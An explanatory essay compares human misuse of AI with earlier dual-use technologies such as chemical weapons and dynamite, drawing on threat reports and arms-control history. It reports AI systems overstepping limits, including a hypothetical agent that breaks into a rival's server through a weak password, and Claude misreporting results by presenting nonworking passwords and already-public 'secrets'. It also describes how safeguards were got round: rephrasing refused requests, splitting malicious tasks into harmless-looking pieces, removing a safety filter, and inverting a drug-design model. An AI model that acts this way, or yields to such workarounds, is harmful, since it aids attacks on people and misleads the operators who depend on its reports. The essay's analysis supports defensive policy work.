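# Human misuse of advanced AI compared with earlier dual-use technologies

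## What counts as human misuse of AI

Human misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that people cause by how they choose to use AI systems. A fraudster who fills a dating app with fake profiles written by AI misuses it. So does a police office that uses a model to pick out citizens for officers to stop before they can file a petition. People also misused earlier dual-use technologies, meaning those that serve both beneficial and harmful ends, including chemistry, nuclear physics, biology, aviation, radio and the machines that kept population records. Comparing AI with these technologies requires applying the same definition of misuse to all of them, which is difficult because people who write about AI do not agree on what "misuse" covers.

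*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) was the first broad statement of the problem. The 26-author report grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017, and noted that nobody had yet analysed AI and malicious intent comprehensively. It divided threats by what an attacker undermines: digital security (automated hacking, tailored phishing), physical security (consumer drones turned into weapons) and political security (surveillance, propaganda, faked video). It predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and therefore available to more people, make some new attacks possible, and make attacks better aimed and harder to trace. The report excluded unintended harm, indirect harm such as mass unemployment, and harm that arises when non-malicious parties race each other.

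*Catastrophic AI misuse*, by 80,000 Hours, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. In it, 73% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, and 73% about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The answers do not show whether respondents thought these outcomes were likely or were concerned only because the harm would be so great.

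### Misuse, malfunction and structural harm

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetent use. That is too narrow for a comparison with older technologies. It would exclude much of the harm done by the chemical industry, for example, because that harm was not intended. Misuse should cover any human choice that leads to harm, including a careless one.

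In a malfunction, unlike in misuse, the system does something nobody asked it to do, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits someone. By 2019, most discussions of AI risk classed every risk as either misuse or accident. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this leaves out harm that occurs when nobody misbehaves and everything works. Its example is the European railway system before 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, this helped bring about a war that most of the parties thought they were fighting in defence. Under the paper's test, a cause is structural if changing one person's behaviour would have left the risk about the same.

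*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. It divides malfunction into misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm the developer did not intend, and mistakes, where it does so unknowingly. Referring to the developer's intent makes sense for a company deciding what to block, but a general definition would be better based on what happens to the victims. Under the paper's definition, a security ministry that trained its own model to hunt dissidents would be both user and developer, so nothing it did with the model would count as misuse.

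Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that fixing malfunctions in AI could make misuse worse, because a system that reliably pursues its user's goals is more useful to a user with bad ones. They find that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but think that methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

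### How people reach a model, and what it can do for them

Most people use an AI model as a service. The developer keeps the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) on its own or rented computers, and users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can apply safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, blocking some of them with classifiers, watching accounts for suspicious patterns and banning users. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer then has no such control. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

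Determined misusers find ways around AI companies' controls. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company detected. Resellers opened accounts in bulk under false identities and passed customers' requests through American servers to get round Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries. Criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When Claude refused requests from a platform for life scientists, the platform sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. Some users also combine hosted services with models they run themselves. A consultant in Mali had Claude design a surveillance system that ran on a local model, so the system kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

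Much of this work involves agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out many steps towards a goal, rather than only answering as a plain chatbot does. Agents matter for misuse because the user does not have to understand each step and often does not look at it.

In late 2026, frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, can do much of the work of a programmer or research assistant. The Malian consultant, apparently a single subscriber, had Claude do most of the engineering for a platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Russian-speaking hackers had agents rewrite their malware until security products no longer detected it. In about an hour, a reseller's customer obtained a complete grant application, with hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan, for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Misusers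 still faced physical limits. The dating-app operators hired real people for live video calls, and a weapons group in Yemen that wrote guidance software with Claude test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. None of these users had access to Anthropic's strongest models, which have tighter safeguards.

### Reckless, malicious and oppressive use

Users can be classified by their intent and by their power over the people they harm. Power here means the ability to arrest, punish, dismiss or otherwise control someone. A state, for example, has this power over its citizens.

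Human misuse of AI can be oppressive, malicious or reckless. Use is oppressive when those in power watch, silence, punish or control people in violation of their rights. This does not require personal malice, since an official who compiles a watchlist may believe that he is keeping order. If the user holds no such power, the category depends on their intention. Use is malicious if they intend to injure, rob, deceive or spy on others unlawfully, and reckless if they intend no harm but disregard a risk that they know of or ought to know of.

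Other schemes divide the field differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and under malicious use it covers crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. It has no separate chapter on repression by governments or carelessness by users. A comparison with earlier technologies needs to treat both separately because the remedies differ so much. For example, police can arrest a fraudster but are unlikely to act against repression that they carry out themselves.

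### Four hard cases

Surveillance may be lawful where it takes place. Anthropic found users linked to Chinese municipal security bodies who employed Claude for "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One of them, apparently at a police academy, got it to name ten private citizens for measures such as coercive summonses and the interception of petitioners. These users were doing their jobs, presumably within Chinese law. The definition of oppressive use refers to rights because, if it relied on local law, a government could exempt its own conduct by legalizing it. The Malian platform is an easier case, since its designer built it to avoid the court orders that Malian law requires for certain records. But people disagree about rights. Anderljung and Hazell call misuse an "undeniably contentious and political concept" and keep to cases that large parts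 of society would see as harmful. That approach works for a list of petitioners to intercept, but no definition will settle how much bulk collection a democracy may allow its intelligence services under court supervision.

A government that spies on people it does not govern is engaged in malicious use if the spying is unlawful where they live. The Russian-speaking hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and drone makers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that ties them to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. Their operation fits the definition because Russia does not govern the people whose mail they took. An American operation against a Russian ministry would fit it too, even though nearly all states spy and their own laws permit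 it.

Whether a misuse of AI counts as oppression depends on the victims' situation, not on where they live. Anthropic describes an operation, aligned with the Chinese government, to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. It counts as oppressive use even though the targets lived abroad, because the operator singled out people whose relatives in Xinjiang gave the Chinese state leverage over them.

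A scientist's work may contribute to a vaccine or a weapon. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic says of the scientists in this and four similar cases: "We do not assert that they intended harm." It could not easily have known their intentions. Harmful intent may also lie with the people directing the work rather than with the scientist using the AI. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed that they were doing basic or defensive work.

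On this evidence the scientists are not malicious users. They may be reckless, but that depends on how safely they handle the virus and who oversees them, and chat logs contain little information about either. Anthropic does not offer its models in their countries, so even a researcher there with peaceful aims would have to hide, which makes their use of hidden accounts weaker evidence of malice. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

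Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to find out what a rival charges, and to keep trying until it has the prices. The agent discovers a weak password on the rival's server and uses it. Shah and colleagues would not class this as misuse, because the manager never asked for a break-in. They would class it as misalignment or a mistake, depending on what the agent "knew", although they allow that real cases will mix their categories. But the manager chose the task and the tools, and chose not to set limits. Whether that was reckless depends on what such a person ought to have known, which changes over time. Agents broke into the systems of real organisations during tests in 2026, and a manager who has read about those break-ins has less excuse than one who gave the same instruction two years earlier.

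A single case can involve both misuse and malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators at first blamed a poor vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineering, more careful engineers or less pressure from management might each have prevented the death.

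### Where the evidence comes from

Four main kinds of evidence bear on AI misuse, and each is blind in its own way.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Developers set it tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, or have staff try to misuse it without doing real harm. Shah and colleagues concede that an attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Anthropic points out that an alarming result cannot show that anyone would ever use the capability for a weapon. The security company SOCRadar, in its summary of the International AI Safety Report, adds that performance in tests before release often fails to predict what happens afterwards.

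Controlled trials more directly measure uplift, which is how much AI adds to a person's existing ability to do harm. Organisers give one group a model and another only ordinary resources, then compare how they do on the same task. They cannot let volunteers build a weapon, so the task is a harmless substitute. The groups tend to be small, and better models are in use by the time the results appear.

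Court records are the most reliable source on who did what, but they arrive years late, cover only people who were caught and prosecuted, and rarely involve governments. Press reports appear sooner but are less precise. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that scientists had used the company's models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic's report does not claim. Incident databases repeat such errors when they draw on the news. They also count different kinds of incidents together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts incidents from a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as shares of all harm labels. These shares show how often each type of harm appears, but not how severe it was.

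Threat reports document real cases of misuse, which no test can do. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so they can't be used to determine how common misuse is or whether it is growing. A count is better for that, and Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity, though this covers only people who were caught. The company can observe its own platform, but not open-weight models or competitors' services, and it often loses track of a case before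 any harm occurs. For instance, it could not confirm whether testimony that an Emirati influence operation had ghost-written for the UN Human Rights Council reached its audience.

The source of the reports also matters. The National (2026) quotes a complaint on social media that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify and the press repeats them. The complaint has some merit, since in the distillation cases Anthropic is the injured party and the accused are its Chinese competitors. A ban is not proof of harm either, because Anthropic bans people for breaking its terms, which include its list of permitted countries. It banned the researchers in two of the biological cases because of where they were.

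However, the report also includes a fair amount that is unflattering to Anthropic. Claude refused one "stability maintenance" request, then complied when the user rephrased it. In an Iranian case, it refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces. Outsiders can also check a few of the cases, though most of the others depend on Anthropic's word. Microsoft had described the Russian hackers' attack through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026, and the findings on one surveillance vendor match what Forbidden Stories journalists published in 2023 from leaked Colombian military files.

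## Dual use and the example of chemistry

The term "dual use" has two meanings. In export law, it describes goods, software and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on sensitive exports, uses this meaning. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief on AI from the Centre for Future Generations, does too. In research ethics, the term describes work that serves a good purpose but that someone could use to cause harm. American rules on pathogen research use this wider meaning and count dangers to public health, crops, animals and the environment.

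Most misuse of AI has nothing to do with armies, so the ethical meaning of "dual use" suits it better. Software that writes fake dating profiles, for example, does a lot of harm but has almost no military use. Lawmakers have not settled on either meaning. A 2023 US executive order called powerful general-purpose models dual-use because they might help people make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or deceive the public, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act does not apply the term to AI models. As the Centre for Future Generations notes, the Wassenaar rules and the EU's export regulation cover software for developing weapons but exempt software that is "generally available to the public". Read literally, that exemption would seem to apply to any open-weight model.

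The ethical meaning of "dual use" is too broad, because it covers nearly everything. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, observe that most scientific research has some aspect that people could misuse. In 2000 Japan put export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2 because its graphics processor could in principle have helped to guide a missile. A definition this broad is accurate, but regulators can't use it because it applies equally to a games console and to the ingredients of a nerve agent.

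A more useful question is how much extra work the bad use takes compared with the good one. Extra work here means the knowledge, skill, materials, equipment and time that the good use does not already supply. If the bad use takes little extra work, nobody can restrict it without also restricting the good one, but if it takes a lot, the authorities can leave the good use alone and watch the steps in between. Uranium enrichment gives a measure of this gap, since most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 percent of the fissile isotope and a bomb needs about 90 percent. Chemistry has no such scale, but its history includes some bad uses that took very little extra work and others that took a lot.

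### Fertiliser, gas and pesticides

Plants need nitrogen but cannot take it straight from the air. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber combined nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, the starting point for most modern fertiliser. Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF turned this into an industrial process, and the first factory opened at Oppau in 1913. By common estimates, crops grown with such fertiliser now feed nearly half the world's population, or close to four billion people.

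Ammonia is also used to make explosives. During the First World War a British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre, its main source of nitrates, and ammonia plants supplied the munitions factories instead. Without that ammonia, Germany would probably have run short of explosives long before 1918. Much the same plants could supply farmers or the army.

Haber also directed Germany's first large gas attack. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened almost 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Wartime reports gave a death toll of 5,000, but many later estimates are closer to 1,000. Chlorine was already a bulk product of the German dye industry, so nobody had to invent a poison or build a factory for it. But delivering the gas took a specially trained unit, thousands of buried cylinders and a long wait for the right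 wind.

By the end of the war the two sides had used about 51,000 tons of chemical agents. Historians estimate that these caused between 500,000 and 1.3 million casualties, and the usual figure for deaths is about 90,000. Haber received the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his ammonia synthesis.

Nerve agents, which kill by disrupting the signals between nerves and muscles, came out of pesticide research. In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for better insecticides when he made a compound that was dangerously poisonous to people, including himself. German firms had to report discoveries of military interest, and the army began developing the compound as a weapon. Although Germany was rearming, it took more than five years to start producing the compound in bulk, in 1942. The factory made roughly 12,000 tonnes before the war ended, but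 Germany never used nerve agents in battle, partly because it feared Allied retaliation.

The Nazis needed far less effort to use Zyklon B for murder. Degesch, a pest-control company that Haber had helped to set up, developed this cyanide fumigant in the early 1920s to kill insects and rats in ships, warehouses and clothing. From 1941 the SS used it in gas chambers, above all at Auschwitz, to murder around a million people, mostly Jews. The SS bought the commercial product, altered mainly by leaving out the irritant that warned people of the gas.

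The Holocaust was the deadliest use of poison gas in history, and it was an act of oppression rather than warfare. At Ypres, the German army had to get its gas across open ground to soldiers who could run away and who soon had masks, whereas the SS held its victims prisoner. How much work it takes to turn a technology from a good use to a bad one therefore depends on the user as well as the technology, and a government that already controls its victims may have very little left to do.

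### A treaty that forbids purposes

Early bans on chemical weapons were easy to get round. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague promised not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres, Germany released gas from cylinders, which are not projectiles. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but left governments free to make and store them.

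The Chemical Weapons Convention closed both gaps. It opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, and 193 states have joined. Members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so.

The treaty addresses dual use through a rule that lawyers call the general purpose criterion. It counts every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A waterworks may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine for disinfection, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon once someone intends to attack a town with it. Because the rule is based on purpose, it also covers poisons that nobody has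 discovered yet.

Even when chemicals are for a permitted purpose, the treaty requires their types and quantities to fit that purpose. This gives inspectors something to measure, since they cannot see intentions. A laboratory that tests gas masks could plausibly need a few grams of a nerve agent, but not several tonnes.

The treaty also lists certain chemicals in three schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit:

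- Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no use except as weapons or their immediate ingredients. A state may keep no more than one tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- Schedule 2 holds chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, mostly on a modest scale.
- Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. It includes phosgene, which both sides used in the First World War, and hydrogen cyanide, the poison in Zyklon B.

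The three schedules roughly rank chemicals by how likely they are to have a peaceful purpose, with the tightest limits on the least likely. But the schedules serve only to direct verification, as Brackmann and colleagues explain. A chemical on none of them, such as chlorine, can still be illegal as a weapon.

Companies report their production to their governments, which pass the figures on to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW then inspects a selection of plants. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), the British government called for the organisation to restore 241 routine industry inspections.

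The treaty has had most success with declared arsenals, and few other disarmament treaties have eliminated as much of a class of weapon. By 2022, according to Brackmann and colleagues, members had destroyed more than 99 percent of their declared stockpiles under OPCW verification. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023, which brought the total destroyed to about 72,000 tonnes.

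### Violations in Syria and elsewhere

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's estimate. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation removed and destroyed them, but this did not end the programme. OPCW investigators later found that President Bashar al-Assad's forces had used sarin and chlorine and that the Islamic State group had used sulphur mustard. By January 2026, the investigators had named the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

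Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In April 2026 the OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 locations might have been involved in the programme and that its staff had visited 20 of them. The next month its experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In August they verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs. According to Defence24, 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's original declaration are still open.

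Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty in 2021 and restored them in July 2026. Syria's foreign minister said eighteen suspects, including senior officers, are in custody and face a special court, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

Inspectors doubted Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons for a decade but could not find what it left out. They reached the hidden weapons because the government fell, and a treaty cannot bring that about. But the OPCW had recorded the gaps in the declaration and who carried out particular attacks, and investigators can now use those records.

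Small quantities are even harder to police, because an assassin needs so little of a nerve agent that checks on arsenals and factories may miss it. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in September 2017, with OPCW verification. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent of a type that Soviet scientists had developed. The British government blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies responsibility.

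### A drug-discovery model in reverse

The work needed to turn an AI system from a good use to a bad one varies with the harm. A model that can write a sales letter can write a phishing letter with no extra work. Surveillance takes little more, since a program that finds patterns in telephone records for a network operator can find a journalist's sources for the police. Chemical weapons are a more complicated case, as a well-known experiment showed.

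Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference series on how new science affects arms control, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to talk about how people might misuse its technology. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* recounts how the invitation led Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and his colleague Fabio Urbina to try such misuse in an experiment. Their software proposes new molecules and scores them with the help of a model that predicts toxicity. Normally, high predicted toxicity lowers a molecule's score, which steers the search towards safer drugs. The researchers reversed this so that high predicted toxicity raised the score.

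In under six hours the system proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the model predicted would be more toxic. The researchers presented the result in 2021 and published it in March 2022, without the operational detail. News coverage tended to overstate it, as in Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). The software had only listed candidates. Nobody made the molecules, tested their toxicity, or worked out how to deliver them.

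*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, rightly says that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a tool for designing medicines, but did not show that any particular molecule was toxic. Reversing one setting switched the software from its good use to its bad one, though turning the list of molecules into a weapon would still have taken a great deal of work.

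The data scientist Chris von Csefalvay described that remaining work in *A different shade of grey* (2022), a reply to the experiment. He argued that no model of the time could reliably predict whether a chemist could make a proposed molecule at a reasonable cost. A weapon also has to survive storage and spread properly, and toxicity scores measure neither. He also doubted that anyone needs new nerve agents when the old ones are deadly enough. Brackmann and colleagues, three of whom work for the Swiss laboratory that co-organises the conference, likewise thought a known agent easier to make than a new one. History supports them. Schrader's discovery was the quick part of the German programme, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trouble producing an agent that chemists had known for decades.

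Ekins, Urbina and their co-authors proposed restrictions on access to such software, a hotline for reporting suspicious work and more ethics training for students. Von Csefalvay objected that this would hamper honest researchers without stopping a determined state, which could build its own tools. He is probably right about states, but his objection is weaker when applied to companies checking who their customers are. Those checks would be only a small burden on honest researchers and may deter people who could not build the software themselves.

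The experiment is more than four years old, and the technology has advanced since. The OPCW convened AI experts in April 2024, co-hosted a conference in Morocco that October and set up a working group of 15 specialists for 2025. The group's report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contains 16 recommendations. Its main concern has widened from designing molecules to include making them. Software can also plan how to make a compound, and some laboratories use robots to run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. In principle, someone could combine these services to design and obtain a complex molecule without handling ingredients or equipment.

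That would shorten the part of the process that the 2022 experiment left out. It has not happened on any scale, and the working group notes that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research. But it would weaken the traditional detection method of watching who buys suspicious chemicals and equipment.

AI creates more problems for the treaty's schedules than for its ban on chemical weapons. The ban covers any poison intended as a weapon, including one designed by software. But the schedules name particular chemicals and families of chemicals, and the OPCW working group believes that current controls miss thousands of relatives of known agents, some perhaps as lethal. The group wants the OPCW to use the same kind of software to find these gaps before anyone exploits them.

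The OPCW working group also recommends a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries on chemistry platforms or anonymous connections used for sensitive queries. Most of these signs would appear in the records of software companies and remote laboratories. The treaty's routine inspections cover sites that make or handle chemicals, and a company that only sells software has nothing to declare. For now, the group proposes to keep a register of these vendors, tell them about the risks and encourage them to screen their customers.

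## Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and state hackers

The Swedish chemist Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer way for miners and railway builders to blast rock. It needed almost no extra work to become a weapon, because a charge that splits granite will also wreck a carriage or a police station. In February 1880 the Russian revolutionary group Narodnaya Volya exploded dynamite beneath the dining room of the Winter Palace in St Petersburg. The tsar was late for dinner and survived, but eleven people died. Irish republicans bombed London in the early 1880s, and anarchists bombed Paris in the 1890s. Terrorists adopted dynamite faster than armies did, because it was too unstable and shattering to fire from long-range guns.

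### Dynamite, the Kalashnikov and small groups

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a political scientist who studies terrorism, built a general theory on such cases in her book *Power to the People* (2019). She distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. In a closed revolution, governments or scientific elites restrict access, as they did with nuclear weapons and radar. In an open one, anyone can buy the technology, tinker with it and find new uses for it. She argues that open revolutions move lethal power from states to small groups, a thesis she debated with Law, Avant and colleagues in *Roundtable XII-14* (2021). The technologies that spread furthest are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, useful for many things, and usually a step behind the most advanced.

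Cronin traces dynamite bombings in 52 countries between 1867 and 1934 and finds that attacks became more common as the price fell. Her second example is the Kalashnikov rifle, which began as a closed technology. Stalin kept it secret, but his successor Nikita Khrushchev supplied it to allies, who set up their own factories. Rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949, and 55 percent after 1950. Cronin cautions that the rifle was only one reason for the increase. The same decades brought the collapse of the European empires and superpower backing for insurgents, so the figures can't show how much of the change was due to the rifle.

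For years, most governments were reluctant to restrict access to dynamite, despite a run of accidents and attacks, because railways and mines depended on it. Nobel's patents did not limit its spread either, since competitors brought out as many as 125 varieties. In April 1883, during the Irish bombing campaign, the British Parliament passed the Explosive Substances Act in a single day. The Act required anyone who held explosives in suspicious circumstances to show a lawful purpose or face prison. The Chemical Weapons Convention adopted a similar test of purpose a century later. The Irish campaign petered out in 1885, but it is hard to judge how much the law contributed, because informers and arrests had broken up several of the bombing teams by then. The United States had no permanent nationwide licensing of explosives until 1970.

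Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, objects that Cronin treats states as the source of order and small groups as the source of danger, although new technology also helps governments do harm. She adds that low cost and ease of use attract honest users as much as terrorists, so regulation can easily affect both. Another reviewer, Jennifer Spindel, asks why some violent movements win followers while others with the same tools stay obscure. Studying two weapons that did spread could also make cheapness and simplicity look more decisive than they were. Cronin partly addresses this problem by also looking at weapons that did not catch on in the same way, including guncotton, gelignite and a range of other firearms.

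AI fits most of Cronin's description. A leading chatbot costs about $20 a month, takes instructions in ordinary language and serves many purposes. But as Spindel had already noticed with consumer drones, the maker of a connected device can collect data each time someone uses it, whereas Nobel learned nothing about what customers did with his dynamite. AI companies can publish threat reports because they have this kind of data.

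There is little evidence about terrorists' use of AI, and much more about its use in cyberattacks. A soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to local police. American prosecutors say that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also consulted an AI chat program. Only the attacker died in each case, and neither case shows that he would have failed without AI.

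### Break-ins run by AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack to approve the next stage. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and "secrets" that were already public, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic was the only source for this account, and some outside researchers complained that it had not published the technical traces needed to verify it.

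Other evidence from that year also suggested that AI helped people who were already skilled. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), an annual survey by an American security company, describes attackers in 2025 using AI mainly to speed up and troubleshoot existing techniques. To do this successfully, they usually needed technical expertise and the ability to spot the model's errors.

The Russian-speaking hackers whom Anthropic calls GTG-20006 in its September 2026 report gave more of their routine work to AI agents. The agents rewrote malware, registered web addresses, set up servers, sent deceptive emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The operators still decided whom to attack, but otherwise mostly refined the agents' instructions. They stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers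 of drone parts, and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Microsoft's account of the hotel attacks supports part of Anthropic's report, but Anthropic is the only source for how much of the work the AI did.

Criminals used agents in much the same way. Anthropic suspects that several of them are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software supplier and then took data from about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied login tokens covering more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. People still picked the targets, reviewed the results and turned them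 into money. In one case the operators posted stolen material on a public website to pressure the victim into paying a ransom. Anthropic is again the main source for these cases, and it infers the connection to ShinyHunters from the operators' methods and aims.

In October 2026 CrowdStrike published an account of four previously unreported groups active between May and August. According to NDTV, all four had left their AI systems open on the web, so the researchers could see how they worked. The groups used several versions of Claude and the open-weight DeepSeek models, almost always older versions, which cost less. They exploited common weaknesses that their victims could have fixed, and none of them needed a new technique or an unknown security flaw.

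kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, a Russian-language summary, goes through the four groups one by one:

- A Spanish- and English-speaking attacker went after at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina with two copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One chose the next step from a prepared plan and the other carried it out.
- An attacker who probably spoke Chinese targeted government bodies in two countries and companies in Brazil and the United States. One of his two systems could work almost on its own.
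- An Indonesian attacker with limited training gave Claude Code more than 800 ready-made sets of instructions, mostly from public collections. He had to push the model along by hand from time to time, but he still got into several Indonesian government domains.
- A Russian-speaking group started a seven-stage process with a single command and stole corporate customers' data from an American software vendor.

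The summaries disagree about the harm in Argentina. kv.by says that the attacker stole medical records from at least one victim, while Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) says that he broke into all 15 organisations. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when customers worry about them. But it had the attackers' own files, which are better evidence of what the AI did than traces on a victim's network. The files came from attackers who left their servers open, and more careful groups may work differently.

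Later that month CrowdStrike reported a larger campaign by Vapor Panda, a group it links to China. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and telecom companies, in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The group used ARTEX, a free framework that gives a language model hacking tools and splits an intrusion into tasks for several agents, and ran it mainly on DeepSeek. A person typed instructions in Chinese throughout. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's judgement that one operator can probably attack more targets this way than by hand, because the agents can try many routes at once.

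CrowdStrike's figures for Vapor Panda's success vary widely. It confirmed in its report that the intruders went on to work inside the networks of nine organisations, but told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised. The larger count seems to include some compromises in which it had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike also said that a hacker at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, against more than 1,500 with ARTEX. These rates measure effort, and many of the commands may have achieved nothing.

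CrowdStrike is not the only company to have seen ARTEX in use. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Microsoft found a different China-aligned group using it, and that in several cases the group went from first targeting to privileged cloud access in under three hours. Google's analysts had seen extortion gangs use it since late August. One of them, Rohit Nambiar, said there was still no evidence of fully autonomous hacking with no human involved. His account and Anthropic's differ mostly over what to call "autonomous". Anthropic describes some operations as running for hours or days with minimal supervision, but people had chosen the targets in those operations too.

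The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how far models get on their own in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert well over ten hours. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts.

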